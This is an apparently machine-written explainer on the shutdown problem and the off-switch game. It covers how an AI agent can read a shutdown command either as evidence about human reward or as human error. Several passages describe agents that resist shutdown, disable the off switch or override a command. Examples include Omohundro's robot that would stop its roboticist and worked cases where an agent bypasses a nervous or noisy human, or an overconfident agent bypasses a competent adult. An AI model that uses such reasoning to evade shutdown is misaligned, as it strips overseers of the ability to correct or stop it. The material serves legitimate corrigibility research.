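# Whether a shutdown command is evidence about reward or about human error

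## The shutdown problem and the off-switch game

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that does its work well but stops when people tell it to and leaves them able to do so. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a household robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer. One approach keeps the agent unsure what people want. A shutdown command, or *press*, whether by button, word or message, is then evidence that the agent's action was bad, because people tend to stop things that are going wrong. But people also stop things by accident or because they have misunderstood what they see. An agent that knows this can explain a press either as a response to a bad action or as a mistake. How likely it finds each explanation depends on its model of why people press, and this determines whether it has reason to show *deference*, which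 means leaving the off switch working and stopping when told to.

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The shutdown problem arises with an agent that knows about its off switch, can interfere with it, and has a goal it would serve less well if turned off. Many systems don't pose this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and cannot prevent them, so they can stop it whenever they want.

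Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function (the rule that scores outcomes for it) rewards only winning chess games against good players. Because an unplugged robot wins no games, a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average score) acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it also acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

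Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Telling such an agent that its designers meant to give it a different goal would not remove this reason, because the agent would take this as a fact about the designers and a warning that they may try to change it.

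*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains proofs about optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting for a given reward, in Markov decision processes. These are simple mathematical worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects reward. In many of them, shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so entering it rules out every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that it therefore takes a very particular reward function to make shutdown the best choice. The 2019 paper warns that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

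The argument still has a gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that an action that serves one goal may harm the others. Many goals would also be harmed by a catastrophe, when an off switch matters most. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown in that situation, we need to know its goals and how much weight each has. That seems right, so the chess robot example shows only that a fixed goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which other reasons may outweigh.

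### What corrigibility asks for

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe the kind of agent a designer would want instead. Their corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports that they have broken. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

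They then reduce the problem to a single button. The agent's utility function should make it stop when the button is pressed and give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build other agents only if they also obey the button, and it should otherwise pursue its normal task. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem omits the requirement about new agents.

Even getting an agent to respond properly to a shutdown button is hard. Suppose the agent scores points for its task while it runs, and a fixed number of points for shutting down after the button is pressed. If that number is too low, the agent will give up some points to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will give up points to make them press it, and an agent that cannot reach its own button might do this by deliberately causing harm until its programmers react. Soares and colleagues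 examined a way of keeping the two scores equal, so that the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. The resulting agent stops when told, but it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that the machinery it builds stops as well.

They also doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would help much. Their example, which they call overly simplistic, is an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction, with programmers who assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Although it is uncertain about what satisfies people, it is certain that satisfaction is what matters, so an attempt to switch it off gives it no reason to reconsider.

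### The assistance game

In an *assistance game*, the robot is uncertain about the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. A parameter, θ, determines the reward function. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might take, which the human also knows. At every step, both choose an action, observe the other's action and receive the shared reward.

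In this game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the idea as three principles from Russell: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Pressing an off switch is human behaviour, so by the third principle it is information about what the robot should be trying to do.

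### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a machine would let people do that.

The agent is considering one action and moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch; it can propose the action and wait; or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets the action go ahead. The table gives the payoff, which is the same for both players, where *U* is the action's value to the human.

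| Agent's move | Human presses | Human allows |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are a choice of baseline, so *U* measures how much better or worse the action is than stopping. The human's choice makes a difference only in the middle row. The human knows *U* but cannot simply write it down for the agent, which starts with a prior over the possible values of *U*. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model this as an opening move by Nature, which draws *U* and shows it to the human but not to the agent.

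The agent may be uncertain about the world as well as about values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that an agent that knew the human's utility function exactly could still need an off switch, because it might lack a fact that the human knows and might choose an action that the human can see is disastrous.

To decide whether to wait, the agent needs a model of the human. In the game this is a function π(*U*), the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, so that 1 − π(*U*) is the probability of a press. Writing E for the average over the agent's beliefs, the incentive to defer is

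Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, since the action yields its value only if the human allows it. The second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Δ in words as the difference between acting and the next best option, but their equation puts the value of waiting first.) If Δ is positive, the agent does best to leave the switch alone and let the human decide, and if Δ is negative, it does better to act or turn itself off without asking.

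Only π in this formula describes the human. Suppose the chance of a press did not depend on the action's value, as it would not if lightning tripped the switch. Waiting would then be worth some fraction of E[*U*], which cannot exceed the larger of E[*U*] and zero, so the agent would never gain by waiting. Waiting can be the better choice only if presses depend on *U* and the agent believes that they do. An agent that believes the human is perfectly rational never has a reason to bypass the switch, but it may have one if it believes the human makes errors.

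The game is greatly simplified. Disabling the switch carries no penalty, there is one human and one decision, and the human's choice is the agent's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present it, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of more complicated cases, and Wängberg and colleagues note that it applies whenever an agent can hand a decision to a person. Researchers still build on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, keeps the agent's three moves in a version where the players may see only part of the situation.

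### How probable is a press?

An agent that treats a press as evidence needs a rule for changing its mind, and the standard one is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For an agent that wants to know whether its action is bad, the rule reads

P(bad | press) / P(good | press) = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [P(press | bad) / P(press | good)],

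where the vertical bar means "given". On the left are the odds after the press. The first bracket on the right holds the odds before it. The second holds the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a press is when the action is bad than when it is good. Each of the two probabilities in that ratio is a likelihood, or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, "the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data".

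The discussion from here on uses a simple example in which an action is worth +1 to the human if it is good and −*L* if it is bad, with *L* > 0. Switching off is worth 0. The agent believes the action is good with probability 0.9, so acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1*L*, which is positive when *L* is below 9.

Using two values for *U* instead of a whole distribution loses little. Wängberg and colleagues show that the game can be described with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those cases. The example uses the same five. It leaves out variation in value among good actions and among bad ones, which would matter if the human judged large stakes better than small ones.

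Suppose the odds that the action is bad start at 1 to 9, a good action is worth 1, and a bad one loses *L* = 4. If the person presses the off switch for 90 per cent of bad actions and 10 per cent of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a press brings the odds to 1 to 1. Going ahead then has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 × 4, or −1.5, so the agent should prefer to stop. If the person instead presses for 30 per cent of bad actions and 20 per cent of good ones, the ratio is 1.5, a press moves the odds only to 1 to 6, and going ahead still has an expected value of about +0.29. The two cases differ only in what the agent believes about the person.

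In the game a press always stops an agent that has waited, whatever the agent makes of it. Its reading of the press matters earlier, when it decides whether to wait at all. For *L* below 9, where acting at once is the better alternative, the incentive to defer works out as

Δ = 0.1 × *L* × P(press | bad) − 0.9 × P(press | good).

The first term is the harm that presses can be expected to prevent. The second is the benefit lost to *false presses*, presses against an action that was in fact good. The difference is positive exactly when a press would leave the agent expecting the action to do harm, and the agent can work this out before anyone has touched the switch. (If *L* is above 9 the agent would otherwise turn itself off, and what it stands to gain by waiting is permission to carry out an action that is good after all.)

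Once the prior and the stakes are fixed, two numbers in the agent's model of the person remain unspecified, the probability that the person presses the off switch if the action is good and the probability that they press it if the action is bad.

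## Reading a shutdown command as evidence about reward

The simplest values for these two numbers are 0 and 1, so the person never presses the off switch when the action is good and always presses it when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a human rational. They show in Theorem 1 that, for an agent facing a rational human, waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better than either if the agent assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

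### Waiting for a rational human

The proof compares the payoffs for each possible value of *U*. The human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it when *U* is below zero, so an agent that waits receives *U* in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(*U*, 0). Acting at once yields *U* and switching off yields 0, and neither can exceed max(*U*, 0). Since waiting does at least as well for every value of *U*, it does at least as well on average, so Δ cannot be negative.

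Waiting beats acting at once only when *U* is negative, and then by the size of the harm avoided. It beats switching off only when *U* is positive, and then by *U*. The incentive to defer is whichever of these advantages is smaller on average:

Δ = min( E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) ).

If both signs have nonzero probability, both terms are positive, and so is Δ. In the running example with *L* = 4, the first term is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the second is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so Δ is 0.4, the smaller of the two. Waiting is worth 0.9, and acting at once is worth 0.5.

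The result holds even for an agent that is nearly sure its action is good, though its incentive to ask first is then small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure Alice wants the hotel, the figures are 40 and 40.5.

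Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution. The incentive to wait for the human's decision grows as the distribution widens and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction. An agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, even if the human always chooses correctly, and does better not to wait if it thinks the human might choose wrongly.

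### The value of free information

Theorem 1 resembles an older result in decision theory. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Suppose an agent must choose among several acts and can first run an experiment. Without the experiment, it adds up what each act would contribute across all the possible results and takes the act with the highest total. After the experiment, it takes the best act for whichever result occurred, so the value of choosing then is the sum of the best contributions for each result. The two calculations differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum, and a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. The agent expects to gain if different results would lead it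 to different acts.

In the off-switch game, the experiment is to let the human decide. With a rational human, the agent would want to act if the human allows it and stop if the human switches it off. This is why Theorem 1 guarantees a strict gain only if *U* could be either positive or negative.

Good's theorem requires that looking leave the agent's options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello tests a match he has to keep dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Neth doubts that AI agents could be certain of this, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical mechanism can fail. Neth adds that agents which give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes have reason to refuse free information. These doubts do not affect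 the proof of Theorem 1, where the press stops the agent automatically and waiting yields at least as much utility whatever *U* turns out to be.

The two theorems are about different things. Good's agent learns something and then decides for itself, while an agent that waits in the off-switch game hands the decision to the human. If the human is rational, this makes no difference, because the agent would have made the same choice. But suppose Rob, with the range from −10 to 90, thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Alice's answer is wrong. Hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book regardless of what Alice said. Being bound by the answer is worth slightly less than 40. So Good's theorem can give an agent a reason to listen to people, but to have a reason to obey them, the agent must also believe that they press the off switch reliably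 enough.

### Why the press must depend on the action

If lightning trips the switch equally often for good and bad actions, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, so waiting cannot be better than the better of the two. In the running example, acting at once is worth 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.25 if lightning trips the switch half the time.

If a caretaker cuts the power at ten every night, whatever the robot is doing, the shutdown is equally likely whether the robot's action is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the shutdown doesn't change the robot's odds that the action is good.

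It is possible to separate what the agent gains from a human's judgement from what it loses by being interrupted. For an agent that would otherwise act,

Δ = Cov(π(*U*), *U*) − E[*U*] × P(press).

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the human's permission varies with the action's value. The second term is what the agent would lose if presses came at random with the same frequency. (Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper is a version of this formula for normally distributed beliefs.) With lightning, the covariance is zero and only the loss remains. With the rational human and *L* = 4, the covariance is 0.45 and the loss is 0.05, which gives the 0.4 found above. A human who sometimes errs is still worth waiting for if the covariance exceeds the loss.

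### Learning a reward function from a press

The off-switch game has only one action, so a press can teach the agent only about that action's value. A household robot that someone stops as it rolls towards a rug should also learn what to do about the rug in the next room. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe how a robot could draw such lessons from many kinds of human behaviour, including presses. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and interpret each option as a trajectory, meaning a sequence of the robot's states and actions.

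The human can either press "off" or do nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was going to carry out. Pressing "off" corresponds to the same trajectory up to the moment of the press, after which the robot stands still for the rest of the period. A press is then a choice of the second trajectory over the first.

People make mistakes in such comparisons, so the model makes the choice noisy. Let *r* be a possible reward function, *r*(stop) and *r*(continue) the rewards it gives to the two trajectories, and β the noise level, which is 0 for a perfectly rational human and large for one who chooses almost at random. Then

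P(off | *r*) = exp(*r*(stop)/β) / [exp(*r*(stop)/β) + exp(*r*(continue)/β)].

(Jeon and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so their formula multiplies by β where this one divides.) The justification for the formula is that, if all we know about people is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, this distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. To learn from a press, the robot multiplies its prior probability for each reward function by P(off | *r*) and rescales the results to sum to one.

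In the running example, a robot at the edge of a rug is about to cross it to reach a doorway. Standing still is worth 0 and reaching the doorway is worth 1. With probability 0.9 the rug doesn't matter, so continuing is worth 1. With probability 0.1 crossing the rug reduces the reward by 5, so continuing is worth −4. With β = 1, the human presses with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27, if the rug doesn't matter, and with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁴), or about 0.98, if it does. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, so a press raises the probability that the rug matters from 10 to 29 per cent. Continuing then has an expected value of about −0.44.

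The robot also applies what it learned from the press in other rooms. Suppose it later has to get past another rug, and a detour would reduce its reward by 0.6, to 0.4. Before the press, the robot would have crossed the rug, because crossing had an expected value of 0.5. After the press, it takes the detour, even when nobody is near the switch.

### What a press counts against

The example assumed that whatever was wrong with crossing one rug would be wrong with crossing any rug. The robot might instead have concluded that this rug was wet today, or that its whole estimate of what people want was mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an agent should treat being switched off as "an observation that its utility estimate is incorrect", but in a game with one action the agent can't tell how much of the estimate is incorrect.

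Suppose the 10 per cent in the example consists of 6 per cent for a wet rug, 3 per cent for all rugs being off limits and 1 per cent for a thoroughly wrong estimate, and that continuing is worth −4 in each case. All three explanations predict a press equally well, so by Bayes' rule a press raises each by the same factor, to about 17, 9 and 3 per cent, and doesn't help the robot tell them apart. How far the robot generalises from a press therefore depends on its prior, which comes from its designers or its earlier experience. A robot whose prior treats the value of each action as independent will learn only about the act it was stopped in. To find out whether the problem is wider, it needs evidence from other situations, such as whether the same person lets it cross a dry rug the next day.

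A shutdown command also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that learn only from emergency stops. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid stops, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It learned to land when trained with the paper's proposed method, which also keeps the robot close to its starting policy.

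In this analysis, how much a robot can learn from being stopped depends on when the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor stops it at every departure from the best action, the robot can avoid being stopped only by always taking the best action. It has many more ways to avoid being stopped, many of them useless, if the supervisor stops it only for a single bad action in a single situation. Human supervisors are presumably closer to the second case, because few people stop a robot for taking a slightly inefficient route.

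The robot must also work out which part of its behaviour the person was reacting to. If reward adds up step by step, everything before the press is common to both trajectories in Jeon and colleagues' comparison and cancels out, so the press is evidence only against what the robot was about to do. Real people seem to react to earlier behaviour as well. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened, but interventions differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A robot that attributed such an intervention to its latest movement would therefore usually be wrong. However, the participants were taking over the controls rather than shutting the robot down, and nothing dangerous was happening,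 so people with an emergency switch may behave differently.

When something dangerous is about to happen, people have to act on a prediction. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to intervene because they expect the robot to break the jar, and less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. In the paper's model, the person decides without seeing the robot's next action. The chance of an intervention rises with the gap between the value of what the person would do and the value of what they expect the robot to do, minus a constant for the effort of intervening. If the robot was about to swerve, it should learn from the intervention that the jar matters and that people could not see the swerve coming. If it assumed the person was comparing standing still with its actual plan, it would wrongly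 conclude that swerving is bad.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that people provide information when they don't intervene. In the rug example, silence is stronger evidence than a press. A person watching the robot stays silent with probability 0.73 if the rug doesn't matter and 0.02 if it does, so silence lowers the probability that it matters from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. This inference is weaker when pressing the switch takes effort, since a person may let a small fault go if the switch is across the room.

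### When the human could have corrected the robot instead

So far the human could only press the off switch or do nothing. Often they could also push the robot onto another path or tell it what to do, and then their choice of the off switch over these alternatives is informative too. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback *meta-choice*. In their model, the human first picks a kind of feedback, with a probability proportional to exp(*V*/β₀), where *V* is the reward they can expect from using that kind and β₀ is the noise in this first choice (here too, Jeon and colleagues write the inverse). The human then picks a particular piece of feedback of that kind, such as a push in a certain direction.

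The options a person passed over can help show how much of the robot's plan a shutdown command counts against. Suppose the person who switched the robot off at the rug could instead have steered it around, which would have subtracted 0.6 from the value of the outcome. If the rug was the only problem, steering would have been worth 0.4 and switching off 0, so a sensible person would usually have steered. If nobody wanted the robot to go through the doorway at all, steering would have been worth −0.6, and switching off was the better choice. With β₀ = 0.5, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.31 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Switching it off therefore multiplies the odds of the second explanation relative to the first by about 2.5, which is some evidence that a correction would not have been enough.

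Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. A simulated human could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. In another, a correction was better. One robot learned from the human's choice between the two kinds of feedback as well as from the feedback itself, while a second learned only from the feedback. When the human switched it off, the first robot became more confident that lava was bad. When the human corrected it but could have switched it off, it learned that reaching the goal was important. It lost less reward than the second robot in new environments. The two did equally well when the human chose the kind of feedback at random, and the first robot's advantage grew as that choice became less random.

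That comparison gave the robot the correct value of β₀. In a further experiment, averaged over 50 reward functions, Jeon and colleagues had the robot assume a wrong value. If the human was at least moderately good at choosing a kind of feedback, misjudging their skill did little damage to the robot's beliefs. If the human chose at random and the robot took the choice to be deliberate, its beliefs went badly wrong and it lost a good deal of reward. They conclude that it is safer to ignore meta-choice when people are poor at it. This problem seems likely to arise with the off switch. Someone who sees a robot heading for a child will hit the nearest button, and the robot would be wrong to infer that they had considered a correction and rejected it.

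### Assuming the wrong options

All of these inferences depend on what else the robot believes the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about this. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and paying more.

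Their experiments used demonstrations, in which a simulated human shows the robot a path across a gridworld with lava, but the reasoning applies to any choice. They varied which paths the human could choose from and which paths the robot thought were available. If both sets contained the best path, a robot that assumed too few options tended to become overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Often the mistake did not change what the robot did next. The average loss was greatest when the robot wrongly thought the human could choose the best path and also left out options the human did have. It was about 2.1 in that condition, compared with 0.2 or less in the two most similar ones. In such a case the human may pick the better of two bad paths while the robot, unaware of the other, sees them pick the worst path on its list. In one example the robot concluded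 that the human wanted a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of what the human wanted.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming the human has too many options. This advice can fail with an off switch. Their argument that assuming a larger set of options avoids the worst case requires the human to have had at least two, and a person who has left the room can only do nothing. If the robot thinks they could have pressed the switch, it will take their silence for approval. In the rug example, it would lower the probability that the rug matters to 0.3 per cent, even though the silence is no evidence about the rug. A robot that allowed an even chance that nobody was watching would lower it only to about 6 per cent.

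The same mistake can lead a robot to misread a press of the stop button. A remote operator may be able to stop the robot but not steer it. If the robot wrongly assumes the operator could have steered, it will treat the press as evidence that steering would not have helped. It will then start to doubt the whole errand, even though the only problem was the rug.

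## Reading a shutdown command as a mistake

People sometimes stop a robot that was doing exactly what they wanted. They may lean on the switch by accident, panic, or fail to see that the robot has already dealt with the problem. An agent that expects these mistakes has to account for them in the likelihood ratio, because they raise P(press | good). The kind of mistake determines how much that probability rises and for which actions.

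### Kinds of mistake

In a slip, the person judges the action correctly but hits the wrong button. If this happens with the same probability ε every time, they press the shutdown button for a fraction ε of good actions and 1 − ε of bad ones. With ε = 0.05, the likelihood ratio of a bad action to a good one, given a shutdown command, is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The ratio is the same whether the action would scratch a table or burn down the house, because the chance of a slip doesn't depend on the stakes.

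A person can also press the intended button but misjudge the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models this by adding random noise to the human's utility for each option. The human picks the option that looks better with the noise included, but the noise does not change what the outcome is worth. For one common choice of noise, this gives the formula from the rug example, in which a *noisily rational* human presses with probability 1/(1 + exp(*U*/β)). Errors therefore become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 1, such a person presses against 27 per cent of actions worth 1 and fewer than 1 per cent of actions worth 5. So if an action must be either very good or very bad, the agent can treat this person's press as an almost certain sign that the action is bad, which it could not do with someone prone to slips.

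A systematic bias shifts every judgement in the same direction. For example, a nervous passenger might see everything a self-driving car does as worse than it is by some amount *b*. They press the off switch with probability 1/(1 + exp((*U* − *b*)/β)). If *b* is 0.46 and β is 0.49, they press it for 95 per cent of actions worth −1 and for 25 per cent of actions worth +1. The likelihood ratio is only 3.8, so a press is weak evidence that the action was bad. Silence is much stronger evidence that the action was good, because the passenger is 15 times as likely to stay silent when it is.

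Complacency, the opposite bias, makes a press stronger evidence that the action is bad. A supervisor who stops 30 per cent of bad actions and 1 per cent of good ones lets most of the harm through. But the likelihood ratio is 30, so the agent has more reason to believe a press from this supervisor than one from the person who slips one time in twenty. A press is good evidence when the supervisor would rarely stop a good action, even if they miss many bad ones.

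Finally, a person can reason correctly from what they see and still be wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know that a freezer's plug is smouldering might shut down a robot for unplugging it. The chance that a person presses the button then depends on what they can see, so two actions of equal value may draw very different reactions. The robot, having noticed the smoke, can also predict the press and know in advance that it will be mistaken. It can't do this with slips or random misjudgements, because it knows only how often they happen.

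### Believing a press and obeying it

In the running example, a good action is worth 1, a bad one loses *L*, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.10 that its action is bad. Suppose someone tells the agent to stop, but it is still free to carry on. If *p* is the probability that the action is bad given this command, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*) − *pL* on average, and stopping is worth 0. The agent should stop when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*), which is 0.50 for *L* = 1 and about 0.17 for *L* = 5. Both thresholds are above 0.10, so the agent would act without the command.

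The person who slips 5 per cent of the time raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.68 by pressing. The nervous person, who stops 95 per cent of bad actions but also 25 per cent of good ones, raises it only to 0.30. (To compare the two values of *L*, the example keeps these percentages fixed.)

| Person presses for | Probability of bad after a press | *L* = 1 | *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of bad, 5% of good | 0.68 | Stop | Stop |
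| 95% of bad, 25% of good | 0.30 | Carry on | Stop |

The second row shows that believing a press and obeying it are different things. Whatever the value of *L*, the same press from the same person triples the agent's estimate that the action is bad, but still leaves a 70 per cent chance that the press was a mistake. When *L* = 5, the agent stops, because carrying on would lose 0.78 on average. When *L* = 1, it carries on, because that is still worth 0.41 on average. It obeys only when *L* is above about 2.4.

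If the nervous person is as the agent believes, disobeying at *L* = 1 is good for them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But the paper also finds that the robot does worse if its model of the human is wrong, and suggests that robots decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

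An agent in the off-switch game cannot carry on after a press, so it has to make this calculation before deciding whether to wait. With the nervous person, the incentive to defer is 0.095*L* − 0.225, which is +0.25 when *L* = 5 and −0.13 when *L* = 1. In the second case, the agent bypasses the off switch before anyone has reached for it. This seems more troubling than ignoring a single command, because an agent that overrules a command can at least consider it first, and the person knows they have been overruled.

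### An agent that is certain

The formula for Δ also shows why an agent that is certain of *U* never gains by waiting. If the agent knows that *U* is positive, its alternative to waiting is to act and receive *U*. If it knows that *U* is negative, its alternative is to switch itself off and receive 0. Waiting yields π(*U*) × *U* in both cases, where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action, so the incentive to defer is

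Δ = −*U* × (1 − π(*U*)) if *U* > 0, and Δ = *U* × π(*U*) if *U* < 0.

Neither expression can be positive. The first is the benefit lost if the human stops a good action, and the second is the harm done if the human allows a bad one. The paper prints the two cases in reverse, which would mean that an agent with no uncertainty never loses by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude in Corollary 1 that waiting is optimal for such an agent if and only if the human is rational. Strictly, the human only has to be certain to choose correctly about the action being considered.

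They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly identify the problem or respond sensibly. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

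Most people would agree with the car's decision. But the calculation only compares the agent's confidence in its own judgement with its estimate of the human's, so an overconfident agent can reach the same result about a competent adult as about a toddler.

### How much uncertainty makes up for human error

Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper works out the earlier covariance formula for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and extends it to an agent that would otherwise switch itself off:

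Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human corrects the agent by overruling what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a press. If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is permission to go ahead. The second term, the loss from interruptions, is the size of the agent's best guess multiplied by the chance that the human overrules it.

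The first term replaces the covariance and measures the value of the human's judgement. π′, the slope of π, is how fast the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average over the agent's beliefs. A steep slope means that the human distinguishes sharply between good and bad actions. The variance multiplies this slope because even sharp judgement is of little use to an agent that already knows how good the action is. If the average slope is zero or negative, meaning that the human is on average no more likely to allow better actions, waiting can never be strictly better than the alternatives.

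The formula follows from a standard identity for the normal distribution, E[*U* × *f*(*U*)] = μE[*f*(*U*)] + σ²E[*f*′(*U*)]. Putting π in place of *f* shows that waiting is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, acting at once is worth μ, and subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] − μE[1 − π], where E[1 − π] is the chance of a press. If μ is negative, switching off is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the chance of permission. Both agree with the theorem. (The paper's proof sketch attaches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but this doesn't affect the result.)

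For a noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when the human is equally likely to allow the action or stop it, and close to zero when the agent can predict the human's choice. Dividing by β reduces the slope for people whose choices are mostly noise. The table gives the two terms for an agent with μ = 1 and σ = 2, which assigns a 31 per cent probability to its action being bad.

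| Noise level β | Gain from the human's judgement | Loss from interruptions | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.44 | −0.21 |

More noise makes the human's judgement less valuable and also makes them interrupt more often. That the balance tips at exactly β = 2 is an instance of a rule proved by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. With normal beliefs and a noisily rational human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

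|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Their proof rewrites Δ as a multiple of an average over a second normal distribution, whose mean is μ − σ²/(2β). The averaged quantity takes opposite values at *x* and −*x*, so when that mean is zero, these values cancel and Δ is zero.

Under the rule, the agent becomes much less willing to defer as it grows more confident. If it learns enough to halve its standard deviation σ, the human noise it can tolerate falls to a quarter. In the table, an agent with σ = 1 and the same best guess would bypass any human with β above 0.5.

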